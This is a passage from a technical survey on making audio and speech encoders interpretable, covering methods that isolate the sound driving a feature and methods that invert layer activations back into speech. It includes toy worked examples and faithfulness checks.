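Let $a$ be the feature's value at its peak and $S$ the recording's complex spectrogram. Every operation between the magnitudes $|S|$ and $a$ has a derivative, including the pooling into mel bands and the encoder itself, so one backward pass shows how $a$ would respond to a small change in each cell. Multiplying that derivative by the cell's magnitude gives an estimate of the cell's contribution:

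$$C = |S| \odot \frac{\partial a}{\partial |S|}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication cell by cell. The mask $M$ is 1 where $C$ exceeds a chosen threshold and 0 elsewhere, and the isolated sound is

$$\tilde{x} = \mathrm{ISTFT}\big((M \odot |S|)\,e^{i\phi}\big)$$

where $\phi$ is the recording's own phase and ISTFT is the short-time Fourier transform run backwards.

Take a spectrogram with three frequency bands and four time steps, and a "sh" feature that is simply a weighted sum of the twelve cells. Each entry below shows magnitude × weight = contribution:

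| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 8 × 0.5 = 4.0 | 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Middle | 2 × 0 = 0 | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 3 × 0 = 0 | 5 × −0.1 = −0.5 |
| Low | 6 × 0 = 0 | 2 × −0.1 = −0.2 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 9 × 0 = 0 |

The contributions add up to 6.1. With a threshold of 1, only two cells survive:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&1&0\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M \odot |S| = \begin{pmatrix} 0&8&6&0\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

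Those two cells keep their original phases, and the listener hears a short burst of high-frequency sound. The loudest cell in the recording, the 9 at the bottom right, is gone because it has no effect on the feature.

Real encoders are not weighted sums, so the derivative only describes small changes. When a feature is near its maximum, its derivative can be close to zero even for the cells that raised it to that level. A slower alternative is to silence one block of cells at a time and rerun the encoder. SLIME, a 2017 method, does this with regions of a music spectrogram. A two-second clip in Whisper's format has 201 × 200 = 40,200 cells, so blocks of about ten by ten would take about 400 runs.

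Reusing the clip's original phase avoids Griffin-Lim and its watery sound, but that phase comes from the whole mixture. Where the "sh" and a hum share a spectrogram cell, the phase is that of their sum and matches neither exactly. The mask also has to apply to the 201 frequencies of the ordinary spectrogram, because the 80 mel bands that Whisper takes as input have no phases.

### Choi's auralisation of a music network

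An early method for tracing a single channel back to a sound came from music research. *Auralisation of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Choi, Fazekas and colleagues, 2015) used deconvolution, a technique from image models, and added a step that makes its output playable. *Explaining Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Music Classification* (Choi, Fazekas and Sandler, 2016) gives the fuller account. Its network sorted four-second clips into ballad, dance and hip-hop with 75 per cent accuracy. The network had five convolutional layers of 64 channels each, with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block.

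To listen to one channel, they did the following:

1. Compute the clip's spectrogram, and set the phases aside.
2. Run the magnitudes through the network, recording which position held the largest value in each pooling block.
3. At the chosen layer, keep the values of one channel and set the other 63 to zero.
4. Undo the pooling by putting each value back in its recorded position, with zeros around it. If a block held 2, 7, 1 and 3, the 7 returns to its place and the other three become 0.
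5. Set negative values to zero and apply the layer's filters in reverse, which spreads each value over the area it came from.
6. Repeat down to the input. The result has the shape of a spectrogram.
7. Attach the phases from step 1 and invert.

The deconvolved map takes the place of $M \odot |S|$ in the formula, so the channel influences the loudness of each cell as well as the choice of cells. Choi and colleagues listened to the results for four pieces: a Bach piano solo, two Korean pop songs and a track by Eminem. This is what they heard at each depth, with the stretch of spectrogram that a single value in the layer covers:

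| Layer | Area covered | What they heard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 ms × 86 Hz | Onsets of notes and drum hits |
| 2 | 162 ms × 151 Hz | Cleaner onsets, bass notes, fragments of melody |
| 3 | 302 ms × 280 Hz | A kick drum, the onsets of voices and piano, music with its attacks softened |
| 4 | 580 ms × 538 Hz | Sparser patterns that were harder to name |
| 5 | 1,137 ms × 1,270 Hz | "Textures", such as percussion overlapping with harmony |

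The evidence is strongest for layer 1, where the filter weights confirm what the team heard. Some filters respond to vertical edges in the spectrogram, which correspond to sudden starts in the sound. In layer 3, the kick drum came out with very good audio quality, as expected, since both the drum and its phase come from the original recording. By layer 5, the names given to features are mostly guesses. The team suggested that one channel might help recognise hip-hop because it was silent for the Eminem track, the only hip-hop track of the four. They also admitted in 2015 that listening did not make every feature interpretable.

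To go beyond four songs, they built 224 simple test signals from combinations of instrument, chord and key, deconvolved every channel for each signal, and correlated the results. In layer 1, the output changed most with the instrument. By layer 5, it was about equally stable whether the instrument, chord or key changed. A layer-5 sound that is hard to name may therefore come from a channel that is insensitive to the properties a musician would name.

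### Yadav's return to the waveform

*Interpreting Intermediate Feature Representations of Raw-Waveform Deep CNNs by Sonification* (Yadav, 2022) applied deconvolution to a network that takes the raw waveform as input. The output is also a waveform, so no phase has to be borrowed from the original recording. But the saved pooling positions have a similar effect, since they place every reconstructed peak at the time of a peak in the recording.

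He trained the same architecture twice on AudioSet, once with labels and once self-supervised, by teaching it to match two excerpts of the same recording. For each channel, he listened to the results for the five clips that activated it most. In the network trained with labels, the middle layers gave recognisable sounds such as a dentist's drill or a buzzing insect, and layers 8 to 11 gave mostly high-frequency noise. In the self-supervised network, he could still pick out news presenters in the deep layers, and one channel removed the backing music from a rap track but kept the words.

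Yadav offers three possible reasons for the noise: reconstruction gets harder with depth, undoing the pooling leaves gaps filled with zeros, and deep layers trained on labels may keep cues that do not correspond to any audible event. Depth and pooling were the same in both networks, so the difference between them must be at least partly due to training. This is a reason to expect deconvolution to work better on a self-supervised speech encoder than on one trained with transcripts, though the comparison involved only one architecture and used everyday sounds.

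Reversing the layers is harder in practice for wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper, however. Yadav found that the sounds became much worse when the network used strides instead of max-pooling to shorten its input, because strides leave no record of where the peaks were. All seven of wav2vec 2.0's convolutional layers use strides, as does the second one in Whisper. Transformer blocks also have no simple filters to reverse.

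### Sounds that explain a class decision

Most later work starts from a classifier's output rather than from one of its features. Bicer, Götz and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recognise acoustic scenes and filtered each recording to keep the parts that contributed to the decision. They built the filters from two kinds of heat map. Grad-CAM weights the channels of a late layer by how much each one raises the class score and adds them up, which gives a coarse map. Guided backpropagation follows the derivative back to the input and discards negative values on the way, which gives a finer map. Either method would work for a single feature if $a$ replaced the class score.

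Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2022), in *Listen to Interpret*, play components instead of cells. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates a spectrogram $X$ as a product $WH$, in which each column of $W$ is a fixed spectral pattern and each row of $H$ gives that pattern's loudness over time. They learned 100 patterns from a collection of environmental sounds called ESC-50. A second network then read the classifier's hidden layers and produced an $H$ that had to do two things: rebuild the recording through $W$, and allow a small added layer to reproduce the classifier's answer. The weights of that small layer show which components matter for the class. The waveform for component $k$ comes from a soft mask and the recording's own phase:

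$$X_k = \frac{w_k h_k}{\sum_l w_l h_l} \odot X$$

If component $k$ supplies 3 of the 4 units of energy that the model assigns to a cell, the cell keeps 75 per cent of its value. The explanation depends on how well the second network imitates the classifier. Their top predictions matched in 66 per cent of clips, so for about a third of clips the components explain a prediction that the classifier did not make.

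Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, dropped the dictionary and trained a decoder to produce the mask from the classifier's activations. Their method, L-MAC, minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{in}}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(M\odot |S|),\hat{y}\big)-\lambda_{\text{out}}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f((1-M)\odot |S|),\hat{y}\big)+\lambda_s\lVert M\rVert_1$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the classifier's decision and $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the output $f$ disagrees with it. The classifier should make the same decision from the masked sound but not from the remainder, and the last term keeps the mask small. Fifteen people rated sounds isolated from five mixtures, giving L-MAC an average of 64 out of 100 and *Listen to Interpret* 51. In *LMAC-TD* (2024), Mancini, Paissan and colleagues attributed artefacts to the borrowed phase and replaced the mask on the spectrogram with a speech-separation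 network that outputs a waveform. Nineteen listeners rated the best versions of LMAC-TD higher than L-MAC.

| Work | What the listener hears | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | One channel traced back to a spectrogram, with the original phase | A single feature |
| Yadav | One channel traced back to a waveform | A single feature |
| Bicer and colleagues | The recording through a filter made from a heat map | A class decision |
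| Parekh and colleagues | Selected spectral patterns, with the original phase | A class decision |
| Paissan and colleagues | The recording through a learned mask, with the original phase | A class decision |
| Mancini and colleagues | A waveform from a separation network | A class decision |

### What exists for speech

Work on speech has mostly explained a model's output too. Paissan and colleagues mention two earlier projects, from 2018 and 2020, that covered speech in white noise and learned which parts of the spectrogram had to stay clear for recognition. *Listening with Attention* (2026) links each piece of a speech recogniser's transcript to the stretches of time it came from. To test how it ranks the frames, it restores the highest-ranked ones first to a masked recording, then deletes them first from the full recording. If the ranking is good, the transcript should recover quickly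 in the first test and degrade quickly in the second. The paper treats these curves as supporting evidence rather than proof that the chosen frames are sufficient, and it lists the lack of a study with listeners as a limitation.

*Interpreting intermediate convolutional layers of CNNs trained on raw speech* (Beguš and Zhou, 2021) averages all the channels of a layer to get a curve over time, which describes the layer rather than a single feature. *Can you hear what I've learned?* (Tomatis, 2025) addresses sonification for transformers using their embeddings, the vectors they compute internally. None of these methods isolates the sound that drives one chosen neuron or SAE feature in an encoder such as Whisper or HuBERT. Nothing technical prevents this, since the gradient mask needs only derivatives and L-MAC's objective would work with $a$ in place of the class score.

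### Why almost any mask sounds natural

A mask can only turn down what is in the recording. If every cell is 0.5, the result is the same recording at half the amplitude. If half the cells are randomly set to 1 and the rest to 0, the result has about half the energy and sounds rough or watery, but the words are probably still intelligible because speech is redundant and the remaining cells have their correct phases. Hearing a clear "sh" through a mask therefore shows only that the recording contains a "sh", which is also audible in the full clip.

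The listening studies do not solve this problem. Paissan and colleagues showed participants the predicted class and asked how well the sound matched the part of the recording that belonged to that class, with attention to audio quality. A good source separator would do well on that question even with no access to the classifier. Parekh and colleagues asked nearly the same question, and they say that a sound can be understandable without being faithful to the network.

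Mancini and colleagues' results show that the explanation may depend very little on the classifier's activations. A setting, $\alpha$, controls how much of the mask comes from these activations and how much from the audio itself. At $\alpha = 0$ the activations contribute nothing, although the classifier's decisions still guided the training. The classifier nevertheless gave its original answer for 86 per cent of the isolated sounds at this setting, compared with 91 per cent at the best setting. The network that produces the mask had apparently learned to remove background noise, which helps with almost any class. The activations did matter on a stricter measure, the share of clips for which isolation made the classifier more confident. This share was 47 per cent without the activations and 70 per cent at the best setting.

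Some heat maps also barely depend on the network's learned weights. When Paissan and colleagues replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, L-MAC's masks soon lost their focus, but Grad-CAM's hardly changed. A filter made from a map like Grad-CAM's can therefore produce a pleasant, recognisable sound that gives listeners almost no information about what the network learned.

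### Feeding the sound back

The most direct check is to run the isolated sound through the encoder and measure the feature again. Dividing the new value by the old one gives the share of the response that the sound produces by itself. In the toy example, this is 6.4 / 6.1, or 105 per cent. The value rises because the mask also removed two cells that were lowering the feature's value.

The encoder has to receive the same waveform that the listener hears. A masked spectrogram usually matches no real waveform exactly, so after inversion some energy leaks back into the silenced cells. L-MAC is trained and scored on the masked spectrogram. *AnomSep* (2026) points out that neither L-MAC nor *Listen to Interpret* guarantees that the classifier will repeat its decision when given the waveform. The classifier often changes its decision even when given the masked spectrogram. On noisy ESC-50 clips,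 it chose the same class only 42 per cent of the time with L-MAC's mask, 33 per cent with Grad-CAM's and 6 per cent with guided backpropagation's. Mancini and colleagues feed the waveform itself back during training, which may be part of why they reach 91 per cent.

*Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) counts a neuron as strongly active above 60 per cent of its maximum and weakly active below 20 per cent, and describes such cut-offs as heuristic. They would do as rough pass and fail marks for the feature's activation on the isolated sound. A low activation does not always mean that the mask chose the wrong cells, since the feature may also need context that the mask removed.

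### Removing it

The opposite check is to remove the isolated sound from the recording and see how far the feature falls. Because the inverse transform is linear, subtracting the isolated waveform from the recording gives exactly the same result as applying a mask of $1-M$. In the toy example, the feature drops from 6.1 to −0.3.

L-MAC does well on the removal test. On clips with added white noise, its masks covered about 6 per cent of the spectrogram, and removing those cells lowered the class score almost as much as removing everything (0.33 against 0.34). But a correct mask can also fail this test. *Phoneme Discretized Saliency Maps for Explainable Detection of AI-Generated Voice* (2024) describes a classifier trained to detect Gaussian noise. The map correctly highlighted the noise, but removing the highlighted cells left a little of it behind, and the classifier still detected it. Similarly,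 if a feature responds to "sh" and a clip contains two, removing one would leave the other to activate the feature. If the isolated sound activates the feature but removing it changes little, the recording probably contains the cue elsewhere too.

Yadav subtracted the sound reconstructed for the most active channel from each recording, and the accuracy of sound recognition fell sharply. He took this as confirmation that the reconstructed sounds contain what the channels respond to. But the test measured the network's final answers, not the channel's own value. His procedure also scales every reconstructed sound to the same peak level as the recording. Subtracting any sound that loud might well have reduced accuracy, so the result needs to be compared with the effect of subtracting an unrelated sound at the same level.

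### Comparing it with a random mask of equal energy

The comparison mask should keep the same total energy but choose cells regardless of the feature. In the toy example, the real mask kept two cells with an energy of 8² + 6² = 100. Two cells picked at random would have an energy of only 46 on average, too little for a fair comparison. A fair comparison mask could keep the cells with magnitudes 9, 3, 3 and 1, whose energy is 81 + 9 + 9 + 1 = 100. The feature's value is 0.4 with this mask and 6.4 with the real one.

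Parekh and colleagues' comparison does not control for energy. Removing the relevant components lowered the class probability by a median of 0.113, while removing an equal number of random ones lowered it by less than 0.0001. But their measure of relevance includes how active a component is in the clip, so the relevant ones tend to be loud. Many of the 100 components are presumably almost silent in any five-second recording, so removing them would have little effect. The gap is evidence that loud, relevant components matter more than randomly chosen ones, but not that they matter more than other components of the same loudness.

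A single random mask may do well by luck, so it is better to draw 99 and rank the real one among them. The real mask would come first by chance only one time in a hundred. Scattered random cells also sound rougher than a compact patch, and some features may respond to the roughness. Sliding the real mask along the recording by a random amount avoids this because it preserves the mask's shape, although the volume must then be adjusted to match the energy. Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *AGRI-Fidelity*, use such shifts to judge explanations of classifiers that detect disease in the sounds of chickens. A classifier may rely on the hum of the barn's fans, and a mask that isolates the hum would pass a removal test. They shift the masks from four classifiers independently and check whether the masks still agree. Shifting removes agreement about a cough but not about a steady hum, so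 agreement about the hum counts as no better than chance. That suits a vet, who wants to exclude the fans, but a feature in a speech encoder may really respond to hum. A listener who relied on shifted masks alone would then wrongly reject hum as the explanation.

A feature's response to a sound can also be compared with its response to noise. *Enhancing How Large Audio-Language Models Hear* (2026) scores each neuron in an audio encoder by its peak activation on a real clip minus its peak on Gaussian noise of the same length and roughly the same mean and variance. The paper scores whole clips, but it would be easy to do the same with an isolated sound such as a "sh", to find out whether the feature responds to that sound in particular or to any hiss at the same level.

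These comparisons matter more for L-MAC than for a gradient mask, because L-MAC is trained to optimise what the first two checks measure. A flexible decoder could learn masks whose odd patterns push the classifier towards an answer. Paissan and colleagues addressed this by removing the highlighted cells from the data and training a new classifier on what was left. Its accuracy fell faster than when they removed cells at random, so the highlighted cells contained information that a different network also needed.

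Even a mask that passes every check cannot separate sounds within a single cell. If the "sh" and the hiss of a cheap microphone occupy the same frequencies at the same moment, the isolated sound contains both. AudioLIME, a method for music, separates a recording into sources such as voice and drums before switching them on and off, so it can separate overlapping sounds. It only works when a separator for those sources exists, and separating speech from microphone hiss is more realistic than separating a "sh" from the start of the vowel that runs into it.

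## Can a layer's activations be turned back into speech?

An inverter is a network that rebuilds sound from a layer's activations. Unlike a mask, which only returns parts of the original recording, it can show what the layer has lost. If the rebuilt sentence has the right words but an unfamiliar voice, either the layer no longer holds the speaker's voice or the inverter failed to recover it. It gets harder to tell which as inverters improve.

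### Training an inverter

The encoder stays frozen. A researcher runs ordinary recordings through it and stores, for each recording $x$, the activations $h_\ell(x)$ at the chosen layer $\ell$ and the mel spectrogram $M(x)$. This takes no transcripts or labels, since every recording supplies its own answer. The inverter $D$, with weights $\theta$, then learns to predict the spectrogram from the activations by minimising

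$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_i \big\lVert D_\theta(h_\ell(x_i)) - M(x_i)\big\rVert_1$$

which adds up the absolute differences over all cells of all spectrograms. Many inverters use squared differences instead. With 80 bands and two spectrogram columns per frame, as in Whisper-small, the inverter has to produce 160 numbers from each activation vector. A vocoder then makes the waveform. Some inverters skip the spectrogram and output a waveform directly. Either way, the test recordings should come from speakers who do not occur in the training data, because an inverter can memorise voices.

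Freezing the encoder matters because training would otherwise teach it to keep whatever the reconstruction needs. In *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) use this effect to build WhisperPro, a version of Whisper meant to keep the tone of voice as well as the words. They retrained Whisper-large-v3 on transcription and spectrogram reconstruction together. A small classifier identified the speaker 61 per cent of the time from the original model's vectors and 88 per cent from WhisperPro's. Accuracy at predicting pitch, sorted into ten bins, rose from 34 to 50 per cent. Speech rebuilt from WhisperPro is therefore poor evidence about what ordinary Whisper keeps.

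### Two small recognisers, layer by layer

Li, Yuan and Lee (2019) say in *What Does a Network Layer Hear?* that they were the first to study a speech recogniser this way. They used two designs. The VGG-LSTM has four convolutional layers followed by five recurrent layers (LSTMs), which carry information along the recording in both directions. The pure LSTM has only the five recurrent layers. They trained an ordinary version of each design on 100 hours of clean audiobooks, and a noise-robust version on data that also included recordings with added noise.

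Li, Yuan and Lee deliberately used a weak inverter, a four-layer Highway network that works on one frame at a time. A Highway network is a feed-forward network whose layers can pass part of their input through unchanged. An inverter with access to the whole utterance could reconstruct a missing consonant from the sounds around it, and a listener would then wrongly conclude that the layer had kept it. They then recovered the full magnitudes with the pseudo-inverse of the mel filters and ran Griffin-Lim, which cannot fill in a voice because it is not trained on data.

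To find out how much of the voice survived, they played pairs of resynthesised utterances to a speaker-verification network, which judges whether two recordings come from the same person. Its equal error rate is the error at the threshold where it wrongly accepts the same share of different-speaker pairs as it wrongly rejects of same-speaker pairs. Chance is 50 per cent, and the network scored 3.34 per cent on the original recordings. These are its error rates on speech rebuilt from the VGG-LSTM, in per cent:

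| Layer | Noise-robust, clean speech | Noise-robust, noise as loud as the speech | Ordinary, noise as loud as the speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 4.38 | 23.15 | 23.18 |
| Convolutional 2 | 4.68 | 24.63 | 25.27 |
| Convolutional 4 | 7.18 | 28.62 | 29.80 |
| Recurrent 1 | 16.48 | 31.50 | 37.66 |
| Recurrent 3 | 30.03 | 34.91 | 44.56 |
| Recurrent 5 | 48.07 | 46.22 | 48.13 |

The first row serves as a control, because a first convolutional layer discards little. The error there is only one point above that for real recordings, so the inverter and Griffin-Lim lose little of the voice when the activations still contain it. On clean speech, the error rises by 44 points, 41 of them after the last convolutional layer. In the pure LSTM, it rises from 6.92 per cent at the first recurrent layer to 46.85 per cent at the fifth.

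A verification network trained on real voices might fail on blurred ones, so Li, Yuan and Lee also tested people. Each participant heard two rebuilt utterances from different speakers, then a third, and said which of the two speakers it matched. The test used ten such triplets for each of six layers. Most people chose correctly for the layers before the first recurrent one, and their errors rose sharply after it, much like the network's. This rules out a quirk of the verification network as the explanation, but people may also find blurred voices hard to recognise.

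The noise experiment is more convincing because it compares two encoders using the same kind of inverter. In one example, piano music plays behind the speech. The spectrogram rebuilt from the first recurrent layer of the ordinary recogniser still contains the piano, while the one from the noise-robust recogniser has lost most of it. The noise-robust recogniser's inverter was meant to reproduce the noisy speech, piano included, but could not do so from that layer. This is consistent with the results on a standard measure of intelligibility, where the gap between the two recognisers' scores widens from the first recurrent layer to the last.

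These were poor recognisers, though. They got between 22 and 31 per cent of words wrong on clean audiobooks, whereas Cui and colleagues measured 4.43 per cent for Whisper-large-v3. There is also direct evidence that larger models do not lose the voice in the same way. *Where Does Timbre Hide?* (2026) trained classifiers to identify speakers from activations, without resynthesis. For a six-layer Whisper encoder, accuracy peaked at 97.5 per cent in layer 3 and was still 92.0 per cent in the last layer. For HuBERT, it fell from 99.5 per cent at layer 5 to 95.3 per cent at layer 12. Picking a speaker from a known set is easier than verifying a stranger, so these accuracies are not directly comparable with an equal error rate. Still, if an inverter working from Whisper's last layer produced a voice nobody could identify, the fault would probably lie with the inverter.

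### Why the output is blurred

Mishra, Sturm and Dixon (2018) explain the blur in *Understanding a Deep Machine Listening Model through Feature Inversion*. They studied a network that detects whether a 1.6-second excerpt of music contains singing. Many different excerpts produce nearly the same activations in a deep layer, so an inverter minimises squared error by outputting their average.

Suppose three people say the same vowel, a layer gives identical activations for all three, and the same cell of their spectrograms holds 9, 1 and 2 respectively. The single prediction that minimises the squared error is the mean, 4, which matches none of them. Li, Yuan and Lee used the absolute error, for which the best prediction is the median, 2. That matches one person in this cell, but the next cell's median may come from somebody else, so the whole column can be a mixture of voices. Blur is therefore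 partly informative, because it marks the details that the inverter could not determine from the activations.

Mishra and colleagues reduced the averaging by adding a second term to the loss. If $\Phi_L$ gives the activations at layer $L$ and $G_L$ is the inverter, they minimise, for each excerpt,

$$\lVert x - G_L(\Phi_L(x))\rVert^2 + \lVert \Theta(x) - \Theta(G_L(\Phi_L(x)))\rVert^2$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here $x$ is a mel spectrogram and $\Theta$ gives the activations at the detector's last convolutional layer, so the reconstruction has to resemble the original both cell by cell and as input to the detector. An inverter trained on the first term alone had a similar or slightly lower reconstruction error. They preferred the combined loss because its output looked closer to the originals, which shows how little the error figure reveals about perceived quality.

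They trained a separate inverter for each of the detector's eight layers. Spectrograms reconstructed from the first two layers were nearly identical to the originals. In those from the last convolutional layer, the harmonics were still visible and the notes began at about the right times. The layer after the final pooling step reduces 4,928 numbers to 256, and its reconstructions kept only some of the harmonics and approximate note onsets. The next layer has 64 numbers, and its reconstructions showed neither harmonics nor note onsets. The inverter for that layer put energy in the high frequencies for excerpts with singing and in the low frequencies for excerpts without it.

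Averaging would explain that last result. If the 64 numbers held only the answer "singing" or "no singing", the best prediction would be the average of all excerpts with that answer. Someone who listened to this average of thousands of short pop song excerpts might wrongly conclude that the layer responds to hiss. Mishra and colleagues worked from pictures instead of listening, and left sonification for later, with an adversarial loss (like HiFi-GAN's discriminators) to make the output more realistic. Their inverters also did worse on songs from a second collection, except the inverters for the first two layers. Both the detector and the inverters were trained on the first collection, so either could be responsible.

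### Rebuilding speech from larger encoders

Newer systems replace the weak inverter with a generative one, which has learned what speech sounds like. Most come from work on voice conversion or audio compression rather than interpretability, so their designers add whatever makes the speech sound good.

In *Voice Conversion With Just Nearest Neighbors*, Baas, van Niekerk and Kamper (2023) add the least information to the activations. They trained a HiFi-GAN to produce waveforms directly from layer 6 of WavLM-Large, without a speaker embedding (a list of numbers that summarises a person's voice). WavLM is an extension of HuBERT that also learns from noisy and overlapping speech. Baas and colleagues first tried layers 22 and 24, which are better for recognising phonemes, but these gave worse pitch and loudness.

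In *InsideSSL*, Sadok and Alameda-Pineda (2026) trained one inverter for each layer of the base versions of wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM. Each inverter is a transformer that covers the whole utterance and turns random noise into a mel spectrogram step by step. A frozen HiFi-GAN then converts the spectrogram into a waveform. They also ran every inverter on the activations of every other layer. For wav2vec 2.0, scores for spoken content stayed above 0.80 across layers 1 to 10 and dropped abruptly at layer 11. Speaker identity carried over less well between distant layers. Inverters trained on deep layers worked fairly well on earlier ones, but inverters trained on early layers failed on deeper ones.

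Sadok and Alameda-Pineda interpret this asymmetry as evidence that deep layers discard acoustic detail. But an inverter trained on layer 3 could equally fail on layer 9 because layer 9 represents the same detail along different directions. Only training an inverter on layer 9 and comparing its output with the original recording can distinguish these explanations. An inverter is usable only for the layer it was trained on, or perhaps for some earlier ones.

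Whisper's encoder is harder to invert. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking Clearly*, trained a HiFi-GAN on its frozen last layer, and the output scored 1.24 on PESQ, a measure of quality on which real recordings reach about 4.5. They then removed two parts of the encoder without retraining it: the nonlinear functions after the first two convolutions, and the numbers that mark each frame's position. A new HiFi-GAN with the same design and training data scored 3.67, so the gain must come from the activations. It also shows that a strong generative inverter cannot always hide a loss of detail. In unmodified Whisper, the correlation between true pitch and a linear prediction from the activations falls from 0.78 to 0.58 after layer 6. But the modified encoder produces different activations, so a neuron in it may not respond to the same sounds as it did in the original.

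The same experiment shows how a vocoder can supply a voice. The HiFi-GAN was trained on LJSpeech, which has a single speaker, so it had only one voice to learn. With the unaltered encoder, the rebuilt and original voices had a similarity of 0.81, but that is no evidence that Whisper's last layer encodes the speaker's identity. When Zhang and colleagues built a complete speech codec and trained it on audiobooks read by many people, the unaltered encoder reached 0.78 with speakers who were not in the training data. That is better evidence, though how strong it is depends on how high two different speakers would score.

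Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *WhisperVC*, turn whispered speech into normal speech. They start from a fine-tuned Whisper-large-v3, without naming the layer, and add a 256-number speaker embedding. One network predicts a coarse spectrogram $M_c$, and a second predicts the missing detail $\hat R$, so that $\hat M = M_c + \hat R$. In training, the second network sees mixtures of random noise $z$ and the true detail $R$,

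$$y_t = (1-t)\,z + t\,R$$

and learns to predict the direction $R - z$ at every $t$ between 0 and 1. If one cell has $z=-1$ and $R=3$, the halfway mixture is 1 and the correct direction is 4. To generate speech, the network starts from fresh noise and takes small steps in the directions it predicts. This is called flow matching, and Sadok and Alameda-Pineda's inverters use it too.

Vocal cords do not vibrate in a whisper, so the recording has no pitch. Any pitch in the output must come from the system, which may infer it from the speaker embedding, the words and the sound of the vowels.

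WhisperPro takes its vectors from layer 16 of the text decoder rather than from the encoder, with one vector for each piece of text in the transcript. Its inverter also receives the transcript, so correct words in the rebuilt spectrogram may not come from the vectors. If a piece of text lasts 0.3 seconds, the inverter has to produce 30 columns of 128 bands, or 3,840 numbers, from that piece of text and one vector of 1,280 numbers. Cui and colleagues use the reconstruction only as a training signal and do not turn it into audio.

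*TIMUSE* (2026), a system for cleaning up speech, adds the most information. It reduces speech to semantic tokens, which are entries from a fixed list that mainly capture the words, and then also gives its synthesiser a spectrogram of the original noisy recording. According to the paper, this is because the tokens omit the speaker's identity and fine acoustic detail. Semantic tokens in general may still carry some information about the speaker. *Where Does Timbre Hide?* counted how often each token occurred in a recording and found that tokens made by clustering HuBERT's activations retained more about the speaker than those of EnCodec, a codec built to reproduce sound.

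| System | Activations | What else the synthesiser receives |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Yuan and Lee | Each layer tested, one frame at a time | Nothing |
| Baas and colleagues | WavLM-Large, layer 6 | Nothing |
| Sadok and Alameda-Pineda | wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, each layer | Random noise |
| Zhang and colleagues | Whisper encoder, last layer | Nothing |
| WhisperVC | Fine-tuned Whisper-large-v3 | Speaker embedding, random noise |
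| WhisperPro | Retrained Whisper-large-v3, text decoder, layer 16 | Transcript |
| *TIMUSE* | Semantic tokens | Spectrogram of the recording, random noise |

### Recovered or made up?

In the example of the three speakers, a weak inverter predicts 4 or 2, and the listener hears a blur. A generative inverter picks 9, 1 or 2 and completes the rest of the spectrum to match. The result sounds like a person, but the wrong one two times out of three. The blur is unpleasant, but it shows where information is missing. The generative inverter hides this gap, which is necessary for a voice-conversion product but has to be avoided when studying a layer.

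A weak inverter can mislead in the other direction, by missing information that the layer contains. The layer may spread a speaker's identity over many frames, or encode it in a way that the inverter's four small layers cannot decode. An error of 48 per cent then means that this inverter could not recover the voice, but a better one might. Invention can also happen outside the inverter. Liu and colleagues compared their system before and after fine-tuning the vocoder, with everything upstream unchanged. One measure of similarity to the true speaker rose from 0.53 to 0.82, while two others barely changed. This increase is not evidence about Whisper, because either the vocoder was adding something of the voice or the first measure is sensitive to vocoder artefacts.

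It is more useful to check whether the output matches the original recording in details the inverter could not have guessed, because how natural the speech sounds does not show what information the inverter received. For example, if a speaker was not in the inverter's training data, but the output sounds more like that speaker than like randomly chosen other people, the inverter's inputs must have carried information about the speaker's voice.

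Where an inverter starts from random noise, one can keep the activations fixed and change the seed, which determines the noise. Suppose a man speaks at 120 Hz and a woman at 210 Hz, and each recording goes through the inverter twenty times. Three outcomes are easy to tell apart:

| Pitch of the man's twenty outputs | Pitch of the woman's twenty outputs | Likely source of the pitch |
|---|---|---|
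| 118–123 Hz | 206–213 Hz | The activations |
| 95–230 Hz | 95–230 Hz | The random noise |
| 198–202 Hz | 198–202 Hz | A default learned in training |

The test needs more than one recording because an inverter can add the same made-up detail every time, as in the last row, and with a single recording this looks just like recovery. Even the first row is not conclusive, because an inverter might infer a low pitch from other signs of a male voice, much as WhisperVC has to do with whispers. To rule this out, one could artificially raise the pitch of the man's recording, leave everything else alone, and check whether the pitch of the outputs rises too. Neither Sadok and Alameda-Pineda nor Liu and colleagues report varying the seed.

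An ordinary HiFi-GAN gives the same waveform every time for a given input, so there is no seed to change. Its consistent output therefore does not show where the detail came from. Standard neural codecs are also deterministic. *DiffSoundStream* (2025) points this out and proposes a decoder that samples the fine detail of the waveform instead.

If a system uses a speaker embedding, one can test what controls the voice by keeping the activations and swapping the embedding. If the voice changes completely, the embedding controls it. The activations may still carry the voice, because the synthesiser may have learned to rely on the embedding as the easier source. To find out, one would have to train a second synthesiser without the embedding and check whether the original voice comes back. A synthesiser like the one in *TIMUSE* can also be run with the tokens blanked out and the noisy spectrogram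 kept, and anything still audible did not need the tokens.

Baas and colleagues kept the synthesiser and changed the activations instead. They replaced each frame of one person's speech with the average of the four most similar frames from another person's recordings. The words remained intelligible, with a word error rate of 7.4 per cent compared with 6.0 for the real recordings, and the voice became the second person's. A verification system trying to tell the converted speech from genuine recordings of that person made errors 37 per cent of the time, where 50 would mean that it could not tell them apart. The figure was 9 per cent for FreeVC, which *One-Step Voice Conversion by Learning kNN Transport in WavLM Space* (2026) describes as combining a restricted version of WavLM's activations with a speaker embedding.

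Neither speaker in these tests was in the vocoder's training data, and only the activations changed, so layer 6 of WavLM-Large contains information about the speaker's voice and the HiFi-GAN uses it. Among these systems, this is the clearest demonstration that a strong synthesiser can reproduce a speaker's voice from the activations instead of supplying its own. The test is easy to repeat with another encoder, given a vocoder trained for the layer and enough speech from the second person. With less than 30 seconds of that speech, both the words and the voice got noticeably worse.

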